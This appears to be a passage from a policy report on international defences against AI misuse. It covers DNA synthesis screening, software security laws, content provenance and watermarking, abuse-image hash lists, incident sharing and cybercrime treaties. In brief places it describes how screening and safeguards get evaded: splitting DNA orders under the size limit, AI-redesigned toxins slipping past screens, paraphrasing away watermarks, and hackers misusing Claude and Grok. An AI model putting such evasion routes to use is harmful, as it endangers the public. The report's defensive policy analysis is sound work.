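| Purchasing bans | Government offices avoid suspect models, but attackers still use them | No change for countries that have a ban |
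| No special limits | The lag alone sets the preparation window | No change |

A country's refusal to join matters most when it has the leading open-weight developer, because the agreement then gains defenders no extra time. Raschka's figures for general ability illustrate this, assuming that defenders' preparation window equals the lag of the best open model. If American developers held back their weights and Moonshot didn't, the window would stay at 93 days. If all Chinese developers held back theirs and Amazon didn't, it could grow to 177 days at most.

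China could therefore lengthen the window more than any other country, though its incentives are mixed. Its government has called for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House Homeland Security Committee, but has reportedly also considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on testing for biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten it too. MacCarthy says the United States would have a stronger bargaining position if it tested open models itself.

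## Defences that work whichever model the attacker uses

An attacker with an unrestricted open-weight model still needs DNA to build a virus, a way into a hospital's network to steal its records, or a website to spread a fake picture. Defences at these points work equally well whoever made the model, so a country can't weaken them by failing to regulate its AI developers. But a country with no advanced AI can weaken them if it hosts a DNA supplier that sells to anyone or a website that ignores complaints.

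### How a DNA supplier checks an order

A laboratory that needs a gene usually sends the sequence to a company, which makes and ships the DNA. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) call this step the key point for stopping misuse because it turns a digital design into physical material. In 2006 a journalist bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not vetted the order properly.

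Suppose a university laboratory orders a gene of 1,500 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. The supplier's software compares the order with sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins. If it finds a close match, a specialist reviews the order, because the match may be a harmless gene that a dangerous organism shares with its relatives.

The supplier also checks the customer. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes Britain's guidance, under which suppliers verify the customer's identity for every order and ask for updated details every 18 months. Customers should say in advance if an order contains a sequence of concern and show that they have a legitimate use for it. For some organisms, they must also prove that they can legally have the sequence. If the customer's answers don't make sense, the supplier can refuse the order and report it.

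### What the screening rules require today

ISO 20688-2, published in 2024, is the main international standard for producing synthetic genes. It covers quality control, and suppliers that follow it are also expected to screen sequences and customers. The standard is voluntary, and governments differ widely in how far they have gone beyond it.

| | Legal force | Who has to comply | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
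| United States | Policy of November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, who must buy from approved suppliers | Loss of funding for up to five years |
| EU | Proposed law, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue |
| Britain | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 | Nobody | None |
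| China | No national screening rules | Nobody, though some large suppliers follow an industry standard | None |

The US DNA screening policy covers every order of 50 nucleotides or more. Suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. One researcher's violation can count against their whole university.

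Until now, suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids have mostly vouched for themselves. Under the new US policy, NIST will set the standards and verify the screeners that check orders, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers (CITI Program, *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). NIST will also test the screeners by trying to get dangerous sequences past them. But its work depends on funding, which Drew Endy of Stanford University calls uncertain (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

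The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. A new machine must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told Science that this leaves out the many machines already in use, which manufacturers may buy back but don't have to. Gronvall also pointed out that people can alter a pathogen without making its DNA from scratch. Kevin Esvelt of MIT objected that people could avoid screening by ordering pieces shorter than the 50-nucleotide minimum from several suppliers.

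The largest gap is that buyers without federal funding, such as some start-ups, can still use suppliers that don't screen orders. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole American market. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June asking for such a law, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers.

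The EU's proposed Biotech Act would cover private buyers from the start. It would also cover benchtop machines and set up an advisory group to watch for new risks, including those from AI models used in biology, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. One reason for the law, according to the text published by the Council of the EU, is that national screening rules are "divergent or absent". France, for example, regulates synthetic DNA from listed pathogens but has never told suppliers how to screen orders, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. Singapore's export law covers such DNA, but its domestic law lists only natural pathogens.

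### Why one supplier that does not screen matters

Screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids costs money and delays delivery. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* warns that careful suppliers may lose customers to rivals that ship faster and ask fewer questions, and that there is no agreed way to check whether a supplier screens as it claims. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* adds that suppliers bear the costs of making society as a whole more secure, which discourages even those who see the value of screening.

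This helps explain why manufacturers are asking for a law that would bind their competitors. Free software also lowers the cost. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science offers an open-source screening program, and its consortium works on common standards, according to *Closing the implementation gap*. Another free system, described in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, keeps customers' designs private. The paper suggests that members of the Biological Weapons Convention may have a duty to require screening once it is free. Manufacturers would still have to pay staff to investigate flagged orders.

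Estimates of screening coverage depend on what one counts. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen, has long estimated that its members hold about 80% of world gene-synthesis capacity. This self-reported figure is little help in judging small suppliers, whose screening Mehta and Hopkins describe as inconsistent. American customers buy about 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US rules could cover roughly half of global orders, since foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell in the US. They made that estimate before the November policy, which will cover fewer orders because it leaves out private buyers.

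In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want to keep attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

Attackers are much more likely to be caught if they don't know which suppliers screen orders. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen, and screening catches 90% of dangerous orders. An attacker who picks one supplier at random has a 72% chance of being caught. If the attacker picks three, there is a 63% chance that at least one order gets through, but a 98% chance that at least one raises an alarm. An attacker who knows a supplier that doesn't screen can order from it without raising an alarm.

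If an attacker knows which suppliers don't screen, screening is only as effective as the weakest supplier. Otherwise, every additional supplier that screens raises the attacker's risk. The public US list may therefore help attackers by narrowing their search for a supplier that doesn't screen, although some suppliers missing from the list will screen anyway.

Screening alerts also have to reach someone who can act on them. American screeners will report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI, but Mehta and Hopkins warn that distrust between the United States and China discourages sharing information about suspicious customers. Companies in the two countries already cooperate on screening itself. BGI and Tsingke, two large Chinese suppliers, belong to the industry consortium and attest that they screen orders, although no Chinese rule requires them to.

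### The gap that AI-designed proteins exposed

Screening software checks for sequences that resemble known threats, but AI can design a protein that differs from a known toxin and might still work like it. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in Science that they had tested the software against such designs. They used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins, producing roughly 76,000 variants, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. They then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through screening tools that suppliers use, without making any of the proteins.

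The tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the altered ones. One tool flagged only about 23% of the variants, according to *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025). The researchers warned the software makers, most of which issued updates. Average detection then rose to 72% of all variants. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues) reports that detection reached 97% for the variants that computer models rated most likely to work.

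The 97% figure is more relevant, because a protein that doesn't work is no threat. But it relies on computer predictions of which variants would work, and nobody has tested those predictions in a laboratory. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, found that recently updated tools performed well against such designs, even in fragments, but still called for new screening methods. The privacy-preserving system's developers also expect AI protein design to gradually weaken screening.

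The repair is encouraging for coordination because a few competing companies fixed a shared weakness without a treaty, before anyone was known to have used it. Suppliers in any country could benefit by updating their software, but those that don't screen gained nothing.

All this is good evidence of what the software detects, but very little evidence of how many attacks it prevents. James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience says the number of people who have tried to order malicious proteins is "close to zero". That may be because screening deterred some people, or because almost nobody wanted to order them.

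### Security rules for software

An attacker can't exploit a flaw that a hospital has already repaired, however good the attacker's model is. From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to deliver connected products sold in the EU without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings, and normally to supply security updates for at least five years. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act will cover a hospital's routers but not its heart monitors, because medical devices have their own rules.

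A Chinese router maker must comply with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to sell in Europe. If maintaining one version is cheaper than maintaining two, it may sell the safer router elsewhere too, including to a clinic in Nairobi. In 2022 the European Commission estimated that complying would cost companies about €29 billion in total and that the law could reduce their losses from security incidents by €180–290 billion a year. However, the Commission was arguing for its own proposal, and nobody can check the forecast until the law applies.

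A second EU law, the NIS2 Directive, covers the organisations that use the software, including power companies, banks and most larger hospitals. They must manage security risks, keep backups, check their suppliers and use stronger logins where appropriate. Fines for the most important organisations can reach €10 million or 2% of turnover. Member states had until October 2024 to put the directive into national law, but in May 2025 the Commission warned 19 of them that they hadn't fully done so.

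Outside the EU, much of the common baseline is advice. In April 2023, US agencies and their counterparts in six other countries published joint guidance on making software "secure by design". They urged manufacturers to take responsibility for their customers' security, for instance by abolishing default passwords. Manufacturers face no penalty for ignoring the guidance, but governments can turn parts of it into law. Britain has banned universal default passwords on connected consumer products since April 2024.

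Open-source code is harder to regulate because its maintainers are often unpaid. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts volunteers who don't sell their software and instead makes manufacturers responsible for the free components in their products. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in one must tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written. Governments can also pay for maintenance directly, as Germany does through its Sovereign Tech Agency. Because this maintenance is a best-shot good, one willing government is enough to provide it for every country.

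Flaws often stay open after a patch is released because organisations take time to install it. Verizon found in 2024 that organisations took about 55 days after a patch's release to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. About 8% remained open after a year. Mass attacks on such flaws typically began within five days. Attackers have since become faster, so these figures probably understate the current problem.

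Basic precautions would stop many attacks, since the AI-assisted attacks that Britain's cyber agency has seen recently exploit old weaknesses. This is better evidence for the precautions than for laws requiring them, because organisations may not comply.

Once a hospital has fixed a vulnerability, a country outside the coalition can't undo the fix, but it can shelter attackers, or its agents can try to corrupt the shared code. In 2024 an engineer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent over two years winning the trust of the tool's overworked maintainer before planting it. Nobody has established who Jia Tan was, though many researchers suspect a government. Paying maintainers would help too, since a project with a second trusted reviewer is harder to take over this way.

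### Showing where a picture came from

Some standards defend against fake pictures and recordings by establishing where a file came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021, publishes the leading one. A camera that uses it computes a hash of the picture and signs the hash with a secret key. If someone later changes the picture, it no longer matches the signed hash. Editing software that follows the standard adds a signed record of each change, so a newspaper can see which camera took the picture and how it was edited afterwards.

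A camera's signature doesn't prove that the scene was real, because the camera will also sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake. The signing can also fail. In September 2025, a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign a picture that it hadn't taken, and Nikon revoked its certificates. The standard is free, but manufacturers have to protect the keys and run the certificate system, which costs more than adding a line of text to a file.

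A missing provenance record doesn't show whether an image or video is AI-made, because most cameras don't create one, screenshots remove it, and websites often do too. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with C2PA data to eight social platforms. Only one told viewers that the video was artificial, and it did so in a place where few would look. The test used a single video, but it showed that the weak point was how the platforms handled the record, which better cameras won't fix.

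A watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the content. One method for text uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two halves at each step, and makes the model favour one half. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 would come from the favoured half. If 140 do, the text almost certainly has the watermark, since chance would produce that many less than once in 100 million texts. Rewriting the text with another model brings the number back towards 100. Image watermarks hide a similar pattern in the pixels, and another model can remove many of them by redrawing the picture.

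A watermark detector can show that a file came from a particular company's generator. If it finds no watermark, the file may still be AI-generated, because someone using an open-weight generator can often switch the watermark off.

Governments have begun to require AI-generated content to be marked. Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has required providers of new generators to mark their output in a form that machines can detect. China has required both visible labels and hidden ones in the file since September 2025. The two sets of rules overlap far more on marking than on dangerous capabilities, so a company could use much of the same technology to comply with both. Neither does much to stop a forger who avoids generators that mark their output, or to help a viewer who misses the label.

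### Finding copies of abuse images

Websites can block a known abuse image without knowing how someone made it. When an analyst at a charity such as the Internet Watch Foundation confirms that an image shows child sexual abuse, the charity computes a perceptual hash, which stays nearly the same if someone resizes or compresses the image. Platforms compare the hashes of new uploads with a list of these hashes and block close matches, without sharing the images themselves. Microsoft helped develop the best-known system, PhotoDNA, in 2009 and lets qualifying organisations use it for free.

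Adults can use StopNCII to help stop intimate pictures of themselves, real or fake, from spreading. It computes a hash of the picture on the victim's own device, so the picture never leaves it, and participating platforms use the hash to look for copies. Since May 2026, platforms in the United States have had to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The EU's ban on nudification apps aims to prevent fake ones from being made.

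Hash lists catch only images that someone has already found and reviewed. An offender with an image generator can make a new one each time, so AI weakens this defence more than it weakens software repairs. Platforms use classifiers to look for new material, but these make more mistakes than hash lists, and people need to check the results. Services with end-to-end encryption can't use their own servers to compare messages with a list.

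Even if a host in an uncooperative country leaves the images online, platforms elsewhere can stop them from spreading to their own users, so each large platform that joins protects people. The matches show that hash lists find copies quickly and on a large scale, but not how many offenders give up and how many move to a service that doesn't check.

### Whether resilience should come first

Some researchers argue that governments should concentrate on these defences instead of trying to keep capable models from spreading. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn that restricting models concentrates them in a few companies, and that such a system fails badly once a restriction breaks. A recipient's email filter, unlike the model that wrote the message, can check who sent it and where its links lead. Such defences also help against attackers who use no AI,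 so money spent on them isn't wasted if the models turn out to be less dangerous than people feared.

This argument is strong for fraud and hacking, because models with few safeguards are already public, most individual attacks do limited damage, and defenders learn from each one. It is weaker where defenders act slowly. Hospitals that take months to install a patch, for example, gain little from knowing about it.

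Others think governments can combine prevention with preparation. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers show a model is safe before publishing its weights, while governments invest in preparing society for misuse. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers preventing biological attacks, including through DNA screening, as well as detecting them, tracing the attacker and responding to the emergency.

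A single failure of biological defence could cause enormous harm, and much of the response begins only after people fall ill. The first Covid-19 vaccine took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, and an international initiative aims to reduce that to 100 days. Suppose doctors discover an outbreak at 100 cases and the number doubles every four days. After 100 days, or 25 doublings, there would be more than three billion cases. A real outbreak would slow down before then as people stayed at home or became immune, but the vaccine would still come too late for most people.

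If masks, clean indoor air and isolation lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, the same 100 cases would grow to 3,200 by the time the vaccine arrived. These measures don't depend on other countries' AI policies, and governments can prepare them without knowing which pathogen to expect. Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, since DNA screening is only one of many tools. But slowing an outbreak that much requires stockpiles and working ventilation to be in place beforehand, as well as public cooperation, which proved hard to sustain during Covid-19.

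In biology, resilience can't replace restrictions on models until these defences exist. The US screening policy won't be fully in force until October 2027, and the EU is unlikely to adopt its law before 2027. Holding back a model with dangerous biological skills in the meantime would give governments time to close the gaps in DNA screening, but the delay would gain them very little if they left the gaps open.

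## How countries share warnings and pursue offenders

Safer software and DNA screening stop some attackers. When one gets through, someone has to warn the next target and find the attacker. If a thief in Brazil uses an American company's closed model and a rented server in the Netherlands to steal patient records from a hospital in Lisbon, each of the four countries holds part of the evidence.

### From detection to charge

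An AI developer can often see an attack first, because the attacker's requests pass through its servers. In September 2025, hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese government used its models against about 30 companies and government agencies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Hackers Use Anthropic AI for Hacking... 80% of Attack 'Automated'*. Anthropic says it spent ten days tracing the operation, closing accounts as it found them and telling victims and authorities. It told the public in November, without naming the targets or their countries. If the hackers had used an open-weight model, the first warning would have had to come from a victim.

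Closing the account protects the hospital but tips off the thief, who can wipe the Dutch server before anyone copies it. The developer usually decides alone whether to close the account immediately, though police might prefer to watch it for a few days while the hospital disconnects its most sensitive machines.

An attacker can continue with another company's model, so other developers need to know about the attack. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a beginner who breached 14 companies with agents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

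Next, the developer tells an authority. Many American developers have voluntary channels to the US government, including CAISI, according to *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026). American officials can then warn Portugal's cyber emergency team, which can warn its counterparts elsewhere. These teams label their messages by colour, from red (for named recipients only) to clear (for anyone). A hospital in a country without such a team may never get the warning.

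Portuguese police now need the account holder's name, the login records and the conversations with the model. They can ask a 24-hour contact point in Washington to have the developer preserve this information for at least 60 days. To obtain it, they then have to send a formal request, which commonly takes months to answer. Data on the Dutch server is much easier to get because, since August 2026, prosecutors in most of the EU have been able to order a hosting company in another member state to hand over data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency.

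The records point to Brazil, which does not extradite its native-born citizens. Portuguese prosecutors would have to send their evidence to their counterparts in Brazil and persuade them to take the case.

Investigators identified suspects in two recent cases, and in both the victims were in the suspect's own country. In October 2026 Seoul police announced that they had caught seven people over the theft of 8.2 million personal records from more than 90 South Korean hospitals, private academies and businesses, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026). The alleged ringleader started using an AI coding agent and Artex, an automated penetration-testing system, at the end of August. 何 (2026), in *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*, reports that he broke into 60 companies in the next 44 days, after taking about a year to break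 into the other 30 or so. He had spent about three years carrying out simulated attacks for a security company, although Korean coverage presented him as an amateur. The case is therefore better evidence that AI speeds up trained attackers than that it creates new attackers.

In Japan, a 15-year-old faces charges of obstructing business after allegedly using ChatGPT to write software that deleted more than 46,000 accounts at an anime company, according to IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026).

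The investigation into the attacks on South Korean banks that began in late September stalled at a much earlier stage. Investigators found traces of Artex there too, but a week later they still had not identified the attacker, according to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026).

### What AI companies tell one another

Companies publish threat reports, which describe in ordinary prose who misused a model, how, and what the company did about it. OpenAI's *Korean-language malware support* (2025) describes how the company banned a group of accounts whose users were developing malware and phishing emails. Their activity overlapped with a campaign against foreign embassies in Seoul that the security company Trellix had already described. OpenAI had seen the attackers preparing their tools and Trellix had seen the tools in use, so the two reports together cover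 more of the activity than either does alone.

Anyone can read these reports, including a bank in a country that has not joined any international arrangement. But they come out weeks or months after the event, and the company chooses which cases to include.

Faster exchange happens in private. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement to share safety information. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), they can share three kinds of information:

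- flaws in models, such as a way around the refusals
- threats, such as signs that a particular group is trying to break into or manipulate a model
- dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or at making CBRN weapons

A company that receives a warning may use it only for safety and security, such as improving a filter or writing a new test, and not to design a better product. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged collections of bypasses and improved their models as a result. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many warnings members share each year. The agreement largely doesn't cover ordinary fraud and fake nudes.

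The agreement's other limit is its membership, which does not include xAI or any Chinese developer. Holmes's *How Bank Hackers Got Claude to Do Their Dirty Work* covers attackers who used both Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok against banks. The Forum plans to try sharing with other AI companies and is exploring how to include governments.

A second scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, is still a proposal. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations that Nvidia helped to start, published a draft on 4 August 2026. Organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence. The exchange would analyse each report, notify anyone affected and look for failures that recur across its members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). It could then publish the lessons as tests or detection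 rules that other organisations can run, as Muncaster (2026) describes in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

No such format currently exists. Security teams already exchange suspicious internet addresses and file hashes in a form that a firewall can load automatically, but a misbehaving agent leaves no such signature. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that there is often no patch to issue for an agent failure, and that reports of near misses would be the most valuable because nobody publishes them now.

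The exchange was designed mainly to deal with malfunctioning agents, so it would catch deliberate misuse only where misuse and malfunction overlap. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance when it published the draft. Amazon and Microsoft contribute to the alliance and also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so they could pass warnings between the two groups if the Forum's confidentiality rules allowed it.

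Several laws make companies cautious about sharing warnings. American antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on, so lawyers worry about a meeting where six rivals discuss what their unreleased models can do. Export controls may cover technical details that a company sends to a foreign firm. Reports to a government agency may become public. Meserole, who runs the Forum, asked Congress in June for clear guidance on all three. A 2015 US law protects companies that share technical signs of a cyberattack. It was not written for tricks that get biology instructions out of a chatbot, and Congress let it lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025.

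The Forum also wants governments to make sure that sharing a warning with other companies doesn't trigger a duty to report it to a regulator. If it did, the Forum argues, companies would share less. The Forum has an interest in this argument, since its members would have to do the reporting. The worry is still reasonable for near misses, which no law could define well, but it is much less persuasive once somebody has been hurt.

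### What counts as an incident

According to 何, only 15 of the roughly 90 organisations had reported any damage when Seoul police announced the arrests. Reporting duties are meant to fill such gaps, but each scheme defines an incident differently.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in 2025. It lists 29 details a report can include, such as the kind of harm, its severity and the type of AI system. Governments can adopt the list without changing what their laws require. The framework sets no deadline for reports and names no authority to receive them.

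Suppose the thief copied the records of 10,000 patients, directing the model at each stage. Nobody was hurt and the hospital stayed open.

| Scheme | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Does the theft count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Harm to which the development, use or malfunction of AI led, even indirectly | None | None named | Yes |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Severe disruption or loss, or considerable damage to other people | First warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 | National cyber authority or emergency team | Yes, and the hospital reports it |
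| EU AI Act | Serious incidents linked to a systemic-risk model | 2 to 15 days | European AI Office | Arguable, and the developer may never learn of the harm |
| California | Mostly deaths, injuries and catastrophes | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | State emergency office | No |
| China | Cyber incidents above a set severity | One hour for critical infrastructure, four for most companies | Regulators or police | No, because leaks of personal data count only from one million people |

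If the attack also closed the emergency department and one patient died on the way to another hospital, a developer that learned its model was involved would have to report to the AI Office. It still would not have to report to California, because that state's law does not count a single death in an attack directed by a person as a catastrophe. If the developer had blocked the thief at the first request, no law in the table would require anyone to report the attempt, although other developers would benefit from hearing about it.

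A more practical problem is that the reports contain different information. The hospital must state in its NIS2 report whether it suspects a crime, but it doesn't have to state whether the attacker used AI, which it rarely knows. The developer knows what its user typed but often doesn't know whether the attack succeeded. A shared case number or a list of the internet addresses involved would help an authority connect the two reports more than an agreed definition would.

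Broad definitions have drawbacks too. The OECD also runs a monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards from news reports. Its entry *South Korea Holds Emergency Meetings Over AI Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) covers officials discussing what might go wrong, and *AI-Assisted Crackdown on Phone Number Spoofing Reduces Phishing Scams in South Korea* (2026) covers police using AI to arrest 84 suspects. Both are worth recording somewhere, but a count of such entries is a very poor measure of misuse.

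### The Budapest and Hanoi conventions

Police in two countries can cooperate only if both countries have laws against the act and a way to exchange evidence. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, opened for signature in Budapest in 2001, provides these for about 80 countries, including the United States, Japan and Brazil, but not China or Russia. Members must outlaw, among other things, breaking into systems, intercepting or damaging data, making tools for such attacks, computer fraud and forgery, and child sexual abuse material. They also run the network of contact points that the Lisbon police used.

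The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime has similar aims to the Budapest Convention and could reach further. Russia first proposed it, the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and 65 countries signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. Gulf Times' *Qatar joins the global community's united fight against cybercrime* lists hacking and fraud offences under the UN treaty that are much the same as those in the Budapest Convention. The UN treaty is also the first to make spreading intimate images without consent an offence, according to Scoop's *Sixty-Five Nations Sign First UN Treaty To Fight Cybercrime*.

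Neither treaty has to mention AI to cover the theft in Lisbon, because breaking in is a crime whatever tool the thief uses. The treaties cover fake images less well. Both let countries exclude abuse images that show no real child, and the UN treaty's definition of an intimate image requires that it was private when it was recorded, but deepfakes are not recorded.

Both treaties divide evidence into three kinds, as SIRIUS Project's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* explains. For an AI service, subscriber information would be the account holder's name and payment details, traffic data would be the times and addresses of logins, and content would be the prompts and answers. Under the UN treaty, countries can request this evidence for any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

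The University of Navarra's *The UN Convention for Cybercrime* warns that the definition of serious crime depends on each country's law and puts journalists and human rights defenders at risk. A country where insulting the president carries a five-year sentence could ask another for a journalist's messages, or for everything the journalist has asked a chatbot.

Supporters can point out that the treaty lets a country refuse a request it believes is meant to punish someone for their political opinions. Its preamble recognises a right to protection from "arbitrary or unlawful interference with one's privacy" (text published by the Council of the EU). Iran lost every vote it called to remove human rights safeguards, according to *The final call* (Walker and Oliveira, 2024). Russia had wanted the treaty to cover offences such as extremism and "discrediting the authorities", according to Meduza's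 *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, but got a treaty on hacking and fraud.

The safeguards work when the country that receives the request wants to use them. Portugal can refuse to hand over a dissident's messages, but two governments that both jail dissidents can help each other. The Budapest Convention allows evidence requests for any crime, with no four-year minimum. Its members rely on knowing one another, since a country outside the Council of Europe can join only if every existing party agrees. A treaty open to every country lacks that protection but can reach the countries where many offenders live.

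The UN Cybercrime Convention takes effect 90 days after its fortieth ratification. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatures but only three ratifications by 4 December. The Budapest Convention needed only five ratifications and still took more than two and a half years to take effect. The United States has not signed the UN treaty, and its State Department told The Record at the time of the Hanoi signing ceremony that it was still reviewing the text.

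Countries can also join the treaty while opting out of parts of it. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, records that Qatar does not consider itself bound by Articles 14, 15 and 16. These articles cover child abuse material, the grooming of children and intimate images, areas where AI has made the problem worse.

Governments are already discussing additions to the UN Cybercrime Convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that China has proposed making it a crime to deliberately spread false information with AI. China also wants companies that provide technical support, advertising or payment services to be liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia's draft covers criminal use of AI, extremism, "offenses involving historical content" and a catch-all for other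 harmful acts. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want evidence of a gap before anyone creates new offences. UN members are to meet in January to consider whether to negotiate any additions.

For hacking, the countries that rely on existing laws instead of creating new AI offences have the better case. Prosecutors in South Korea and Japan are using ordinary laws against intrusion, extortion and obstruction of business, and the use of AI has not hindered them. But some countries' laws still don't cover AI-generated abuse images.

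### An operation across 19 countries

Operation Cumberland was one of the first international operations against AI-generated child abuse images. In November 2024, Danish police arrested a Danish man who made such images and ran a website to distribute them. Users around the world paid a token sum for a password. With help from Europol, the EU's police agency, investigators in 19 countries identified 273 suspects. By the end of February 2025, they had arrested 25 people, searched 33 homes and seized 173 devices. Europol reported that the lack of national laws on AI-made material had made the work exceptionally difficult.

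One arrest in Denmark led police to suspects on several continents, which no country could have managed alone. The partners included Australia, New Zealand and Britain as well as EU members. Europol did not need every country's police to take part, but suspects in countries that did not were safe from arrest unless they travelled. The figures don't measure the amount of abuse material, which may not have fallen because other sites can replace the one that closed.

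Results against fraud are larger but harder to connect with AI. Anjum and Abdalla link to an Interpol announcement of a 2026 crackdown in Africa that led to 1,462 arrests and the recovery of more than $105 million, though those figures cover cybercrime in general. Interpol also helped South Korean police follow a suspected hacker to Thailand in 2025, in a case involving thefts of more than 38 billion won ($29 million, according to The Record). Nobody has suggested that the suspect used AI, but the police work would have been much the same if he had.

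### Planning the response in advance

All these arrangements depend on people knowing what to do when a warning arrives, and Mengesha argues that they won't. AI companies' safety policies describe what each company will do before something goes wrong, such as adding safeguards or holding back a release if a model reaches a certain level of skill at hacking. The policies barely mention what cloud companies, hospitals and governments should do together if the safeguards fail. Preparing for such a failure costs each organisation money, while the benefits go mostly to others, so Mengesha expects all of them to do too little.

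Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as an AI-assisted attack that disables safety systems in biology laboratories. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan in a standard form, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans, point out gaps and conflicts, and run exercises. Organisations with good plans might get lighter regulation or easier access to government contracts. Those that failed to act as promised could lose a deposit.

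Two of the models that Mengesha draws on are older and better tested. One is the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which give a government 48 hours to assess a worrying outbreak and another 24 to report it if it may be an international emergency. Officials must report the outbreak if they judge that it meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to limits on travel or trade. The rule works without a precise definition of an emergency, so it would suit AI incidents well.

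Warning systems work less well when reporting a threat harms those who report it. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. AI companies have a similar reason not to report problems. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models after researchers reported a way around one model's safeguards.

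The International Nuclear Event Scale rates events from 0 to 7, with each level about ten times as severe as the one below. It gives officials and the public a common vocabulary, but a final rating can take weeks. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at 4, then at 5, and only after a month at 7. The scale also does not cover malicious acts. The legal duty to warn other countries comes from a separate treaty that governments wrote after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which the Soviet Union did not disclose until staff at a Swedish power station detected the radiation.

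When radiation and viruses cross borders, other countries can detect them, but only the developer of a closed AI model can see what its users ask it. If the developer doesn't report misuse, victims abroad may find the damage without ever learning its source. A duty to report AI misuse like the one in the health rules would therefore depend more on honesty than those rules do.

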